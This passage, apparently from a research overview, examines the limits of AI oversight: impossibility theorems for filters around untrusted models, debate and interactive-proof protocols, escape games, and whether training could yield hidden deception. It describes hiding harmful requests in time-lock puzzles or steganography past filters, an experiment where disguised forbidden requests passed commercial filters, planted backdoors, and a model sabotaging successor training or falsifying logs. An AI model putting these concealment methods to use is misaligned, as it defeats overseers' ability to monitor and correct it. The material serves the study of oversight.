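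This unused signal was large. In some replies the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these replies, while nine language models averaged 60.9% (guessing gives 50%). In a related test, telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. More capable models did not do detectably better, but the test included only nine models, all of them now old, and could have detected only a large effect.

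A proof that weak detectors must fail has to rule out this kind of fixable mistake. The theorems that do so for filters rely on gaps in computing time or in knowledge of a secret, not on the number of parameters.

### Filters around an untrusted model

The theorems come from *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), which considers an untrusted model with two filters. A prompt filter examines each request before the model receives it, and an output filter examines each reply before the user sees it. According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), most production systems use separate guard models in this way.

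A prompt filter is a runtime detector, and the requests it should block are the triggers. Its designers can query the model while they train the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights at runtime. Ball and colleagues discuss harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, but a hidden request could also be for the model to lie to someone.

The impossibility results for prompt filters assume that the filter has less computing power than the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) gives a commercial reason for this assumption. Companies like filters because they are much cheaper to change than the model, and a filter has to be smaller and quicker than the model it protects. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), notes on a lecture by Gluch, gives two more reasons. If a filter could match the model,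 its owner could use the filter instead. A filter that powerful would also be as hard to make trustworthy as the model.

### A message that takes time to open

The prompt-filter theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that others can read only after a set amount of computation, though the sender can create the puzzle quickly.

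Their version uses repeated squaring. The sender multiplies two secret primes to get a number $n$, picks a starting number $r$, and encrypts the message with a key derived from

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

which is the result of squaring $r$ a total of $t$ times and keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ each time. For a toy example, take the primes 7 and 11, so that $n=77$, and let $r=2$ and $t=10$. Someone who knows only $n$ squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The sender knows the primes and can use a shortcut. The exponent $2^{10}=1024$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by $(7-1)(11-1)=60$, so the answer is $2^4=16$. In a real puzzle, $n$ has hundreds of digits and $t$ may be in the billions.

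Using a thousand processors would hardly help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The puzzle relies on the unproved assumption that there is no other shortcut, and a large enough quantum computer could break it by finding the primes. As *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) points out, the puzzle sets a number of steps rather than a length of time, so a faster computer will open it sooner.

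### The prompt-filter theorem

Take any model $M$ and any source of innocent prompts with enough variety. If repeated squaring is as hard as cryptographers believe, there is a second model $M'$ and an adversarial source of prompts with these properties:

- $M'$ responds to innocent prompts just as $M$ does, with rare exceptions.
- An adversarial prompt makes $M'$ respond as $M$ would to a harmful request of the attacker's choice.
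- No filter that is much faster than $M'$ can tell adversarial prompts from innocent ones, except with a small advantage that shrinks as the puzzles get larger.

An adversarial prompt reads like an innocent one but contains a time-lock puzzle with the harmful request inside. $M'$ has time to open the puzzle and the filter does not. Cryptographers have proved that a message can be hidden in text sampled from a language model without noticeably changing how the text is distributed, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) recounts. A fast filter that recognised the adversarial prompts would have learned something about the contents of a puzzle without doing the squarings, which the hardness assumption rules out. (A filter can always block everything, but then it blocks the innocent prompts too.)

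Here, "much faster" means that if the model can take $t$ steps per token, the filter takes fewer than about $t^\varepsilon$, for some unspecified constant $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ is one half and the model takes a trillion steps, for example, the filter must take well under a million. The theorem does not cover a filter that takes a billion steps, even though that is only a thousandth as many as the model takes. Cryptographers believe that opening the puzzle takes close to the full $t$ steps, so slower filters may fail as well, but the theorem does not prove this.

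Only sequential steps matter here. A larger network does much of its extra work in parallel, so in a single pass it may have only a few times as many sequential steps as its filter. The gap can be much wider if the model writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers.

The theorem also requires the hidden request to be very short, since its length in bits grows only with the logarithm of the puzzle's security parameter, which sets the size of the primes. The proof works only for the squaring puzzle. Ball and colleagues leave open whether the theorem holds for newer time-lock puzzles based on lattice problems, which quantum computers are not known to solve.

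### Secrets shared with the model

Two more versions of the theorem show that any prompt filter that runs in polynomial time can be defeated, even one that runs longer than the model. They assume a gap in knowledge instead of a gap in computing time, and they also assume that the model cooperates.

In the secret-key version, the attacker and the model share a key that the filter doesn't have. The attacker encrypts the request with the key and hides the result in ordinary-looking text. This requires only that one-way functions exist. Hiding a single request requires no assumption if the key is as long as the request.

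In the public-key version, the model has a private key, and everyone, including the filter, knows the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to send the model a hidden request that only the model can read. This version assumes that public-key encryption exists, which is a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. The public key does not help a filter recognise a trigger, unlike the one in the signature backdoor described earlier.

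Someone has to give the model its key and the ability to use it, which Ball and colleagues accept may be uncommon. But two copies of the same model would automatically share any secret stored in their weights.

A filter could try to destroy the hidden request by rewriting every prompt before passing it on. Ball and colleagues connect this defence to watermarks, which are hidden signals that let a developer prove that a text came from its model. If some watermark survives a certain class of edits, a hidden request can survive them too, and a filter limited to those edits will fail. This result again requires the attacker and the model to share a secret key. But Ball and colleagues acknowledge that fully provable watermarking has not yet been achieved, so the theorem does not rule out a filter that rewrites prompts thoroughly.

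### Outputs whose harm nobody can compute

The reply to a request for bomb-making instructions will contain the instructions however well an attacker hides the request, and an output filter can look for them. Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem concerns outputs whose harm is hard to judge, such as their example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

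According to the theorem, for any model $M$ whose outputs are varied enough, there is another model $M'$, about as fast as $M$, whose outputs are harmful under some measure of harm $H'$. No efficient filter can distinguish the outputs of $M'$ from those of $M$, even if the filter runs for longer than $M$ does.

This result also assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure. $M'$ hides a puzzle in its output that is too hard for any polynomial-time filter to solve. $M'$ couldn't solve the puzzle either if someone else had made it, but it only has to create one, which is quick. Giving the filter extra running time therefore doesn't help.

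The proof's weak point is the measure of harm it constructs, $H'$, which counts an output as harmful if the puzzle hidden inside it contains a harmful message. Ball and colleagues interpret $H'$ as the verdict of nature, which no computer has to be able to calculate. $H'$ agrees with whatever measure of harm one started with on nearly all outputs of the original model, but differs on the outputs the proof depends on. The theorem therefore shows that there is a measure of harm for which every efficient filter fails, but it doesn't show that this is true of any harm people care about.

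A message hidden in a puzzle can do harm only once someone opens the puzzle. An accomplice has to do the squarings to read it, and a filter with as much time could do them too. The construction also works with easier puzzles, but it then protects the message only from filters that run for much less time than it takes to open the puzzle.

A simpler example of a hard-to-judge output needs no special measure of harm. Suppose a user asks for a 600-digit number with exactly two prime factors, and a dishonest model knowingly supplies one with three. If cryptographers are right about the two urns in the opening section, no efficient filter could tell this answer from an honest model's. But the filter could ask for the two factors. An honest model could supply them, and the filter could quickly check that they are prime and that their product is the number. The dishonest model therefore succeeds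 only if the filter has to judge the answer without supporting evidence.

### Models built for the purpose

All of these theorems involve a malicious replacement for an honest model. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that the prompt-filter theorem does not show that any particular deployed model is vulnerable, because $M'$ is a newly built wrapper around the honest model. They also note that the theorem does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model. Quanta Magazine reports that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology, which is more than the theorem proves.

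The theorems do not cover detectors that can look inside the model. In the time-lock version, nothing about $M'$ is secret, so an inspector who could read its weights might find the squaring routine and refuse to deploy the model. In the versions with keys, the weights contain the key, and a filter that extracted it could decrypt the hidden requests. Obfuscation like that described earlier might hide both the routine and the key, but that would be a different construction with further assumptions.

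Another advantage of reading activations is that the detector doesn't have to do any squarings itself. Once $M'$ has opened a puzzle, the request is somewhere in its activations, and the detector can look for it there. A small probe might therefore succeed where a much larger external filter fails. *Safety Beyond the Interface* argues more broadly for reading internal states, on the grounds that external guards have no access to what happens inside the model.

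Developers can also control what the model does instead of what it reads. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a monitor that sees every action of a running program, and can stop each one, can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions. Such a monitor would not need to know what a hidden prompt had asked for. This works for actions such as deleting a file, but it is much less useful against deception, because no list can specify in advance which statements would be misleading.

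Amer and colleagues also distinguish the cryptographic limit from undecidability, which can rule out an error-free filter, however slow. Ball and colleagues show that an efficient filter may not exist even where a slow one would make no mistakes.

### Contrived flaws and real ones

Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way, but argue that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves exploited what had looked like a theoretical edge case and took more than 60 million dollars from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on the Ethereum network.

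The precedent is a good reason not to dismiss the theorems, but the comparison is imperfect. $M'$ is designed to open puzzles and obey what it finds, whereas the Ethereum flaw did not require its victims to run software that someone had designed to work against them. Haralambiev objects that ordinary training "is not a cryptographer", meaning that it does not deliberately design models this way.

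Better support came in October 2025 from an experiment inspired by the theorems. According to Quanta Magazine, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues disguised forbidden requests in a form that several commercial models could decode but their filters could not. The filters passed the requests on, and the models answered them. Nobody had built these models to cooperate with an attacker, and the disguise involved no real cryptography. The experiment shows that a harmful gap between filter and model can arise in ordinary products, but it leaves open whether better filters could close it.

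### Can judgement be separated from intelligence?

Ball and colleagues draw a philosophical conclusion from their theorems. They argue that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement, so attaching a separate component to judge what is harmful cannot make a powerful but untrusted model safe.

Ball and colleagues apply this to the "Scientist AI" proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own and could act as a guardrail for AI agents. Bengio and colleagues accept that a guardrail has to be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues reply that it is then unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system at all.

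One possible answer is that the Scientist AI is meant to predict and explain while the agent carries out tasks, so an owner might want both even if they were equally intelligent and expensive. Judging an output can also take less ability than producing it, as when the filter checks the factors of a number. The theorems support the narrower conclusion that an external filter cannot be guaranteed to work if it is much faster than the model, lacks a secret that the model has, or must recognise harm that no efficient procedure can compute.

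Ball and colleagues also suggest that judgement sometimes requires agency, because carrying out an action can be the only way to find out how harmful it is. Their theorem makes such situations conceivable, since $H'$ is a measure of harm that nobody can feasibly predict. But a filter cannot prevent a plan's harm if it has to carry out the plan to discover that harm.

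## How a weaker judge can check a stronger model

A child can check a completed sudoku that she could not have solved, and a weak filter can check two prime factors that it could not have found. In both cases, the solver provides a short piece of evidence and the judge checks it once. A judge who can also question the solver can check much more, including claims for which nobody knows any short evidence.

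### Catching a false total with two random questions

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim. If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier. If it is false, no prover can, except with some small probability.

Suppose a bank's rule approves anyone who has a job or savings. Let $x$ be 1 for applicants with a job and 0 for others, and let $y$ be 1 for those with savings and 0 for others. The decision is $x+y-xy$, which is 1 for "approve" and 0 for "reject". The bank wants to know how many of the four combinations its rule approves. The answer is 3, but a dishonest prover claims 4. The verifier could check all four, but with 50 features there would be about a quadrillion combinations, so suppose it has time to evaluate the formula only once. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means each result is replaced by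 its remainder after division by 101.

1. The verifier asks for a formula in $x$ that adds up the decisions for $y=0$ and $y=1$. The true formula is $x+1$, and its values at $x=0$ and $x=1$ add up to 3. The prover needs a total of 4, so it sends $2x+1$ instead.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and substitutes it for $x$. The prover's formula gives 15, while the true one would give 8.
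3. The verifier asks for a formula in $y$ for the decision when $x=7$. The true formula is $7-6y$, and its values at $y=0$ and $y=1$ add up to 8. The prover now needs 15, so it sends $7+y$.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 20, and substitutes it for $y$. The prover's formula gives 27. The verifier works out the rule itself at $x=7$ and $y=20$ and gets $-113$, which is 89 modulo 101. The mismatch exposes the lie.

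If the total is false, the prover must send a false formula. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so each random number has at most a 1 in 101 chance of hiding the lie, and the prover escapes detection less than 2% of the time. A prime larger than 101 can make escape as unlikely as the verifier wants. With 50 features, the verifier needs only 50 rounds.

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised this method in 1990, and Adi Shamir used it to prove that IP = PSPACE, which means that two classes of problems are identical. IP contains the problems whose answers a polynomial-time verifier can check by questioning a prover. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Both include finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns, which may take exponential time.

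This method is hard to use for overseeing AI because the verifier substituted 7 for a yes or no. A formula has a value at 7, but a loan officer cannot assess an applicant whose answer to "Do you have a job?" is 7. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the theorem becomes false if the computation depends on a black box that only answers the questions put to it, such as a person's judgement.

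### Two models and one judge

Adding a second prover solves this problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each model has a reason to expose the other's falsehoods. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting.

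One example is counting primes. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice says there are 26. She has to split her total into the primes below 50 and those from 50 up, and says 16 and 10. Bob knows that the first figure should be 15 and challenges it. Alice splits that range in turn, Bob again picks the half with the false count, and they continue until Alice claims that a single number, 49, is prime. The judge notices that 49 is 7 times 7. For numbers up to a billion, this would take about 30 rounds, and the judge would still do only a few additions and test one number.

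In a debate, the judge's questions no longer have to be random, because an opposing model that can locate the lie can lead the judge to it. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer when both sides play optimally. A judge who only checks a single model's evidence can handle the smaller class NP. Unlike IP = PSPACE, the debate result still holds when the judge relies on black-box human judgement. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge needs to look at only about $\log n$ places in the transcript, where $n$ is the size of the question.

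Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", since the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In their one experiment, the judge was a small network that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob could challenge the right half only because he knew how many primes it contained. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happens when the honest debater knows an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake.

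In one example, two debaters argue about a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number has factors, though nobody can feasibly find them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there are none below some number $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. If the debaters keep splitting the range, they will almost always end at a small interval that really has no factors, and the dishonest debater will appear to be right.

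The judge can't reject every argument that one side says may hide a mistake, because a dishonest critic can say this about a long and correct argument. Checking steps at random doesn't help much either. If an argument has a million steps and one is wrong, checking a thousand of them finds the mistake one time in a thousand. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would defeat a debate, because the honest side could explain that factoring is hard. They were more worried by their experiments, in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could build an argument from many plausible subclaims without knowing which were false. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied. Honest arguments were also long, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a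 small point for the honest side to win.

If both debaters have limited computing power, the class of problems they can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA. MA contains the claims that have a complete proof of polynomial length that a verifier can check using randomness. The judge can then trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for mistakes or robust enough to still hold despite a few.

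### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, the subject of the 2023 paper, works within this restriction. The first debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the second names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Obfuscation fails because the honest debater has enough time to check the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as the argument grows.

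They also allow for disagreement among human raters. In one example, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of its methods. The model must estimate how likely a human rater is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If the other model objects, the judge asks human raters and compares the estimate with the share who agree that the study is flawed.

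The number of ratings depends on $K$, which measures how much small changes in the raters' probabilities can affect the final answer. It grows with $K^2$ and can be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, even $K=1$ requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because the judge has to detect an error of 1 in 600. These constants come from a proof and could perhaps be lowered. (A version that the researchers checked by computer uses different ones.)

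The larger limitation is that there must be a complete argument that people could check if they had enough time. An expert with long experience may have good reason to be 90% sure of something without being able to write down such an argument. A model may likewise have learned many things that it can't support with such an argument.

### Putting a probability on each part

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims into parts but changes the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Alice then picks one subclaim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

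Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. In the older kind of debate, Bob would challenge one of the ten and lose nine times out of ten. In the newer kind, he can assign each subclaim a 90% probability of being true. If Alice bets that a probability is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Nine gains and one loss cancel out, so on average she wins nothing.

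In general, Bob needs probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth. The proof constructs them by starting with equal probabilities and adjusting them whenever Alice could still make a profitable bet. Each adjustment uses the true answers, so nobody could carry out this procedure, but it shows that a fairly small program for Bob exists. Training would have to find that program. The bound on the program's size contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each claim has to be split into only a few subclaims.

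An honest Alice faces a different difficulty. Suppose her conclusion depends on ten subclaims, all of them true. A dishonest Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This denies her conclusion completely, but he is only 10 percentage points off on each subclaim, so Alice can collect only a small reward for correcting him.

The protocol therefore guarantees that an honest Alice wins only if her argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's probability is off by at most $\varepsilon$,

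$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}]\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

The argument with ten necessary subclaims has $\rho=10$. If the conclusion follows whenever any two of three subclaims are true, $\rho$ is only 1.5. The paper's example is a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so $\rho=4$.

If the debate has $d$ levels, an honest Alice with a stable argument earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average. Against any other Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most

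$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ can be made small by giving Bob more computing power. Stability determines how many debates it takes to notice dishonesty. With three subclaims per step and ten levels, a Bob who challenged subclaims at random would need about $3^{10}$, or 59,049, debates to catch a single hidden flaw. With $\rho=1.5$, the number is of the order of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58.

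An honest Alice can lose the debate if her argument is unstable, but instability can't help a dishonest Alice win, because Bob's guarantee doesn't require stability. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, since one wrong step can ruin them, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check them separately. Their first preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error and are now co-authors of the paper. Another 2026 paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, studies stability under its mathematical name, fractional block sensitivity.

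All these guarantees hold on average over many questions, so a model that answered dishonestly on only one question in a million would lose almost no reward.

### Doing without the second model

Debate also needs two models of similar ability that really oppose each other. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this unrealistic in some settings and return to a single prover. They recover interactive proofs that rely on human judgement for cases where the final answer would stay the same even if a small share of the individual judgements were wrong.

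The verifier can then spot-check the judgements. Suppose the answer stays the same when up to 10% of judgements are wrong. To change it, a dishonest prover has to falsify more than 10%, and 30 random checks would miss all of those only about 4% of the time. The verifier also has to confirm that the prover asked the right questions, which takes up most of the proof. An earlier theorem shows that no such protocol works for every computation, because if a single wrong judgement can change the answer, the verifier may have to check every one. Robustness therefore plays much the same role here as stability does in debate. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) develops further single-prover protocols for robust computations.

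### Measuring oversight across a gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* tested how much a capability gap matters in practice. Models played each game both as a Guard, which tries to keep control, and as a Houdini, which tries to escape it. Each model's wins and losses gave it a separate Elo score for each role. The researchers compared these scores with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

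In debate, the judge was the Guard. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set of questions, neither side improved much with general ability. In the game about backdoors in code, general ability helped the models that wrote the backdoors (the Houdinis) more than the models that tried to spot them (the Guards). This was because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, though those backdoors were no harder to spot.

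Debate's estimated success rate of 51.7% at a 400-point gap is weak evidence that debate can bridge a gap of this size, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The estimated rates for the other games are far lower, but random play almost never wins those games.

These rates assume the best possible chain of overseers. A chain narrows the gap at each step, but every step has to succeed. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, the overseer is 500 points weaker in general ability and 300 points weaker at the game. Overseeing the strong model directly works 15% of the time. With one model in between, each step works 43% of the time, so both succeed 18% of the time. With a third step, the overall success rate falls to 16%.

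The games were also simple, and the Houdinis were playing roles assigned by their prompts. In the war game, an AI model narrated events and decided whether the Houdini had escaped, so the result is weak evidence about whether a Houdini could escape from a real company.

Experiments with human and AI judges compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes these experiments as showing that judges are more accurate with debate than with consultancy if the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors in consultancy occur because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence.

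The newest results are less favourable to AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate improved human judgements but had mixed effects on weaker models. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%. The drop could be chance, as it was not statistically significant at the 5% level. A model can also learn to exploit a weak judge during training, and *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) examines whether the judge's ability or the gap between judge and model matters more.

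### Claims, answers and aims

Debate can bring up facts the judge would never have thought to ask about. In the vault story, a second model could point out the screen in front of the camera, if it knew about the screen and could support the accusation with something the judge could check. If people systematically get even the smallest questions wrong, both debaters have a reason to say what people believe, as the human simulator does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such errors as an open problem, along with debaters who hide information in their subclaims.

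The statement "this model has no hidden aim" is particularly hard to debate. Nobody knows how to break it into steps that a person could verify, for much the same reasons that nobody can reliably label examples of strategic deception. The opponent might be a copy of the same model with the same aim, and might prefer protecting that aim to winning the debate. A model could also debate honestly throughout training and behave differently when it later encounters a trigger, without contradicting the theorems about average reward.

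A developer can use debate to check a model's work without knowing its aims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe one model writing a large change to a program while another looks for mistakes. The second model might claim that a function returns the wrong value, and the dispute might narrow to which version of a library is installed. A person can look up the version and reject the code if it is faulty, whether the first model made an honest mistake or planted a backdoor.

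## Whether training could produce deception hidden this well

The cryptographic theorems all assume that somebody builds the hidden behaviour on purpose. A developer may worry more about a model that becomes deceptive although nobody wanted it to. Whether the theorems apply to such a model depends on what does the hiding, and there are four candidates:

| Source of the hiding | What it controls | Results that apply |
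|---|---|---|
| A malicious trainer | Weights, data and random numbers | The limits on inspecting weights, under their cryptographic assumptions |
| Someone who poisons the data | Some of the training examples | Kaneko's theorem: a defender with enough examples can relearn a trigger condition taught only through labels |
| Ordinary training | Nothing deliberately | None directly, though backdoors offer an analogy |
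| A capable model acting on its own | Its outputs, its use of tools and perhaps a later model's training | The limits on outside filters, plus those for a malicious trainer if it gains control of training |

A capable model that can run software can call a cipher from an ordinary programming library, so it does not need one in its weights. It could use the cipher to hide messages in its outputs, although the calls would normally appear in its tool logs. It would need some control over a training run to hide a backdoor in a set of weights. A researcher at ARC mentions that a model might sabotage the training of its successor. The first model would then be a malicious trainer, and the theorems would apply in full.

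### Training in the attacker's place

For ordinary training, the closest thing to a theory is the analogy Christiano and colleagues draw between backdoors and deceptive alignment. Deceptive alignment, a term from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, refers to a model that performs well only until it sees clues that training is over.

In the four-move game, the original function corresponds to a model that keeps behaving well outside training, and the backdoored function corresponds to the deceptively aligned model. The ordinary inputs correspond to the training data, and the trigger corresponds to what ARC calls a defection trigger, an input containing such clues. Training takes the attacker's place.

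Christiano and colleagues point out a flaw in this analogy. The game requires an attacker whose method works for a randomly drawn trigger. In deceptive alignment, the behaviour has to arise from the model's architecture and training data, and the model's own reasoning determines which inputs set it off. The defender therefore doesn't face an attacker trying to hide the behaviour, but also can't rely on the trigger being random, which the proofs require.

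The game seems at first to favour the defender. An unlimited defender wins when triggers are rare compared with one over the VC dimension, which for a neural network is similar to the number of parameters. ARC argues that deceptive behaviour with more common triggers would not survive training. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters trains on 200 billion examples. A trigger that occurs once in 10 billion examples would come up about 20 times, so there is some chance that training would correct the behaviour. More common triggers would provide many more opportunities for correction. Any deception that survives should therefore have triggers rare enough for the defender to win.

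This argument assumes that training penalises the behaviour whenever it appears. If the people or models grading the answers rated a lie as true, training would reward it instead.

ARC also doubts that the winning strategy would carry over to deceptive models. Relearning the function might reproduce the deceptive reasoning, and other forms of regularisation, which replace a strange function with a more normal one, have a similar problem. Reasoning about consequences is useful in so many situations that regularisation might favour a model that does it, even if that model is deceptive.

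ARC is more hopeful about finding the mechanism a model uses to conclude that it is in training. A detector could then check whether that mechanism is behaving unusually on the current input. The main example of such a defence is still the one for decision trees, which are far simpler than language models. ARC has also suggested making the game more realistic, for instance by limiting the attacker's computing power or letting the defender see every step of the attacker's computation.

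### Why gradient descent is unlikely to find a cipher

Parities show why training has trouble with functions like those in cryptography. Suppose someone wants a model to deceive whenever a secret subset $S$ of the input's $n$ bits contains an odd number of 1s. Let $\chi_S(x)$ be $-1$ on those inputs and $1$ on all others. A network with output $p(x)$ has to learn this function, and $g(x)$ is the rate at which the output changes when one particular weight moves. If training minimises the squared error, the gradient for that weight is

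$$2\,\mathbb{E}[p(x)g(x)]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)g(x)].$$

Only the second term depends on the secret. There are $2^n$ possible subsets, and over random inputs their parities are uncorrelated with one another, so $g$ can correlate strongly with only a few of them. Averaged over all subsets, the square of the correlation is

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_S \mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)g(x)]^2=\frac{\mathbb{E}[g(x)^2]}{2^n}.$$

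With 100 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is typically about $10^{-15}$ times the size of $g$. Training estimates the gradient from random examples, and it would need about $10^{30}$ of them to distinguish a signal that small from noise. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proved that, for any network architecture, the gradient is almost the same for every parity, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help.

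The result does not prove that gradient descent can never learn a parity. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on individual examples. Parities are easy to learn by solving linear equations, and for 100 bits, little more than 100 examples are enough. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) states a belief that gradient descent could learn a random parity if someone chose the network's starting weights carefully enough. A malicious trainer could do that, but developers normally start from random weights.

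*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the result to any class of functions in which one output reveals almost nothing about another. But it also finds that a carefully tuned input distribution can make the gradient informative. For example, if every input contained exactly one 1, each label would show whether that bit belonged to the secret subset. Recent attacks on a lattice problem used in cryptography use specially chosen inputs in this way.

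Pseudorandom functions are even harder to learn, because no efficient learning method can predict their outputs from examples. Haralambiev's theorem about triggers is based on this fact. Better starting weights would not help unless they already contained information about the key.

These results concern a particular secret that someone else has chosen. Ordinary training has no such target and could in principle settle on any well-hidden condition, which a proof that it cannot match a given key doesn't rule out. The arguments against this happening are less formal. Bogdanov and colleagues note that cryptography relies on exact arithmetic in rigid mathematical structures, where a small change can destroy security, and that this arithmetic is hard to express in a network trained on noisy data. Gradient descent also makes small changes that reduce the loss, and half of a signature check does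 nothing useful, so there is no obvious reason training would produce the first half.

If developers penalised a model whenever a detector raised an alarm, training could favour hidden deception, because the model could reduce the penalty either by deceiving less or by becoming harder to detect. But it would only need to evade that one detector, which would take much weaker concealment than a cipher provides.

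Cryptographic hardness can nevertheless occur in a network by accident. Even when the trainer is honest, the frozen first layer that Bogdanov and colleagues study usually maps some vectors almost to zero. If the layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, the best known efficient algorithm finds only vectors that the layer shrinks to about a tenth of the usual size. Training is also an efficient algorithm, so it has the same limitation. An honestly trained network of this kind therefore has pairs of inputs that it processes almost identically, but training could not have given the model a key for finding them.

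ARC considers a looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible, since trained networks are already hard to read. A deceptive mechanism might be spread over many components that also do other work, and current tools might miss it, but no theorem would rule out finding it with better tools. The cryptographic limits are different because any efficient detector that succeeded would also solve a computationally hard problem.

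### What the training history adds

A developer who trains a model has the data, the code and any saved intermediate versions as well as the finished weights. ARC's theorem about circuits shows how valuable such information can be. In the theorem's setting, no efficient defence works without the attacker's original key, but a defender with the key could compute the right answer for the input in question and compare it with the circuit's output.

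A language model's training history contains nothing as convenient as a key. ARC hopes to follow the training and record each piece of structure as the model acquires it. For example, if a model learned a fact about chemistry that people did not know, the record would include that fact, which a monitor could use to recognise a harmful plan based on it. The ARC researcher believes that extracting all such facts may be infeasible from a finished model but feasible during training. Similarly, according to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), predicting the behaviour of trained networks from their weights will probably require access to the training process.

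Keeping the training history is much easier than understanding it. AlphaZero, for example, is a network that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce the whole network, but they don't explain why it prefers one move to another. The ARC researcher suggests adding a series of longer programs that reproduce the network faster, in the hope that these would reveal its structure. Nobody has yet worked out how to do this for a realistic model.

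The history also has to record more than the data and weight updates. A log of those alone would not expose the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, because the trainer tampers only with the random numbers. A capable model with enough control over a training run to plant a backdoor might also be able to falsify the log.

### Does every striking behaviour have an explanation?

In its plan, ARC assumes there is structure to find. Its reason comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why people believe some unproved statements. His no-coincidence principle is that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, the digits of $\pi$ seem to occur equally often, though nobody has proved it. If 11% of them turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect a reason.

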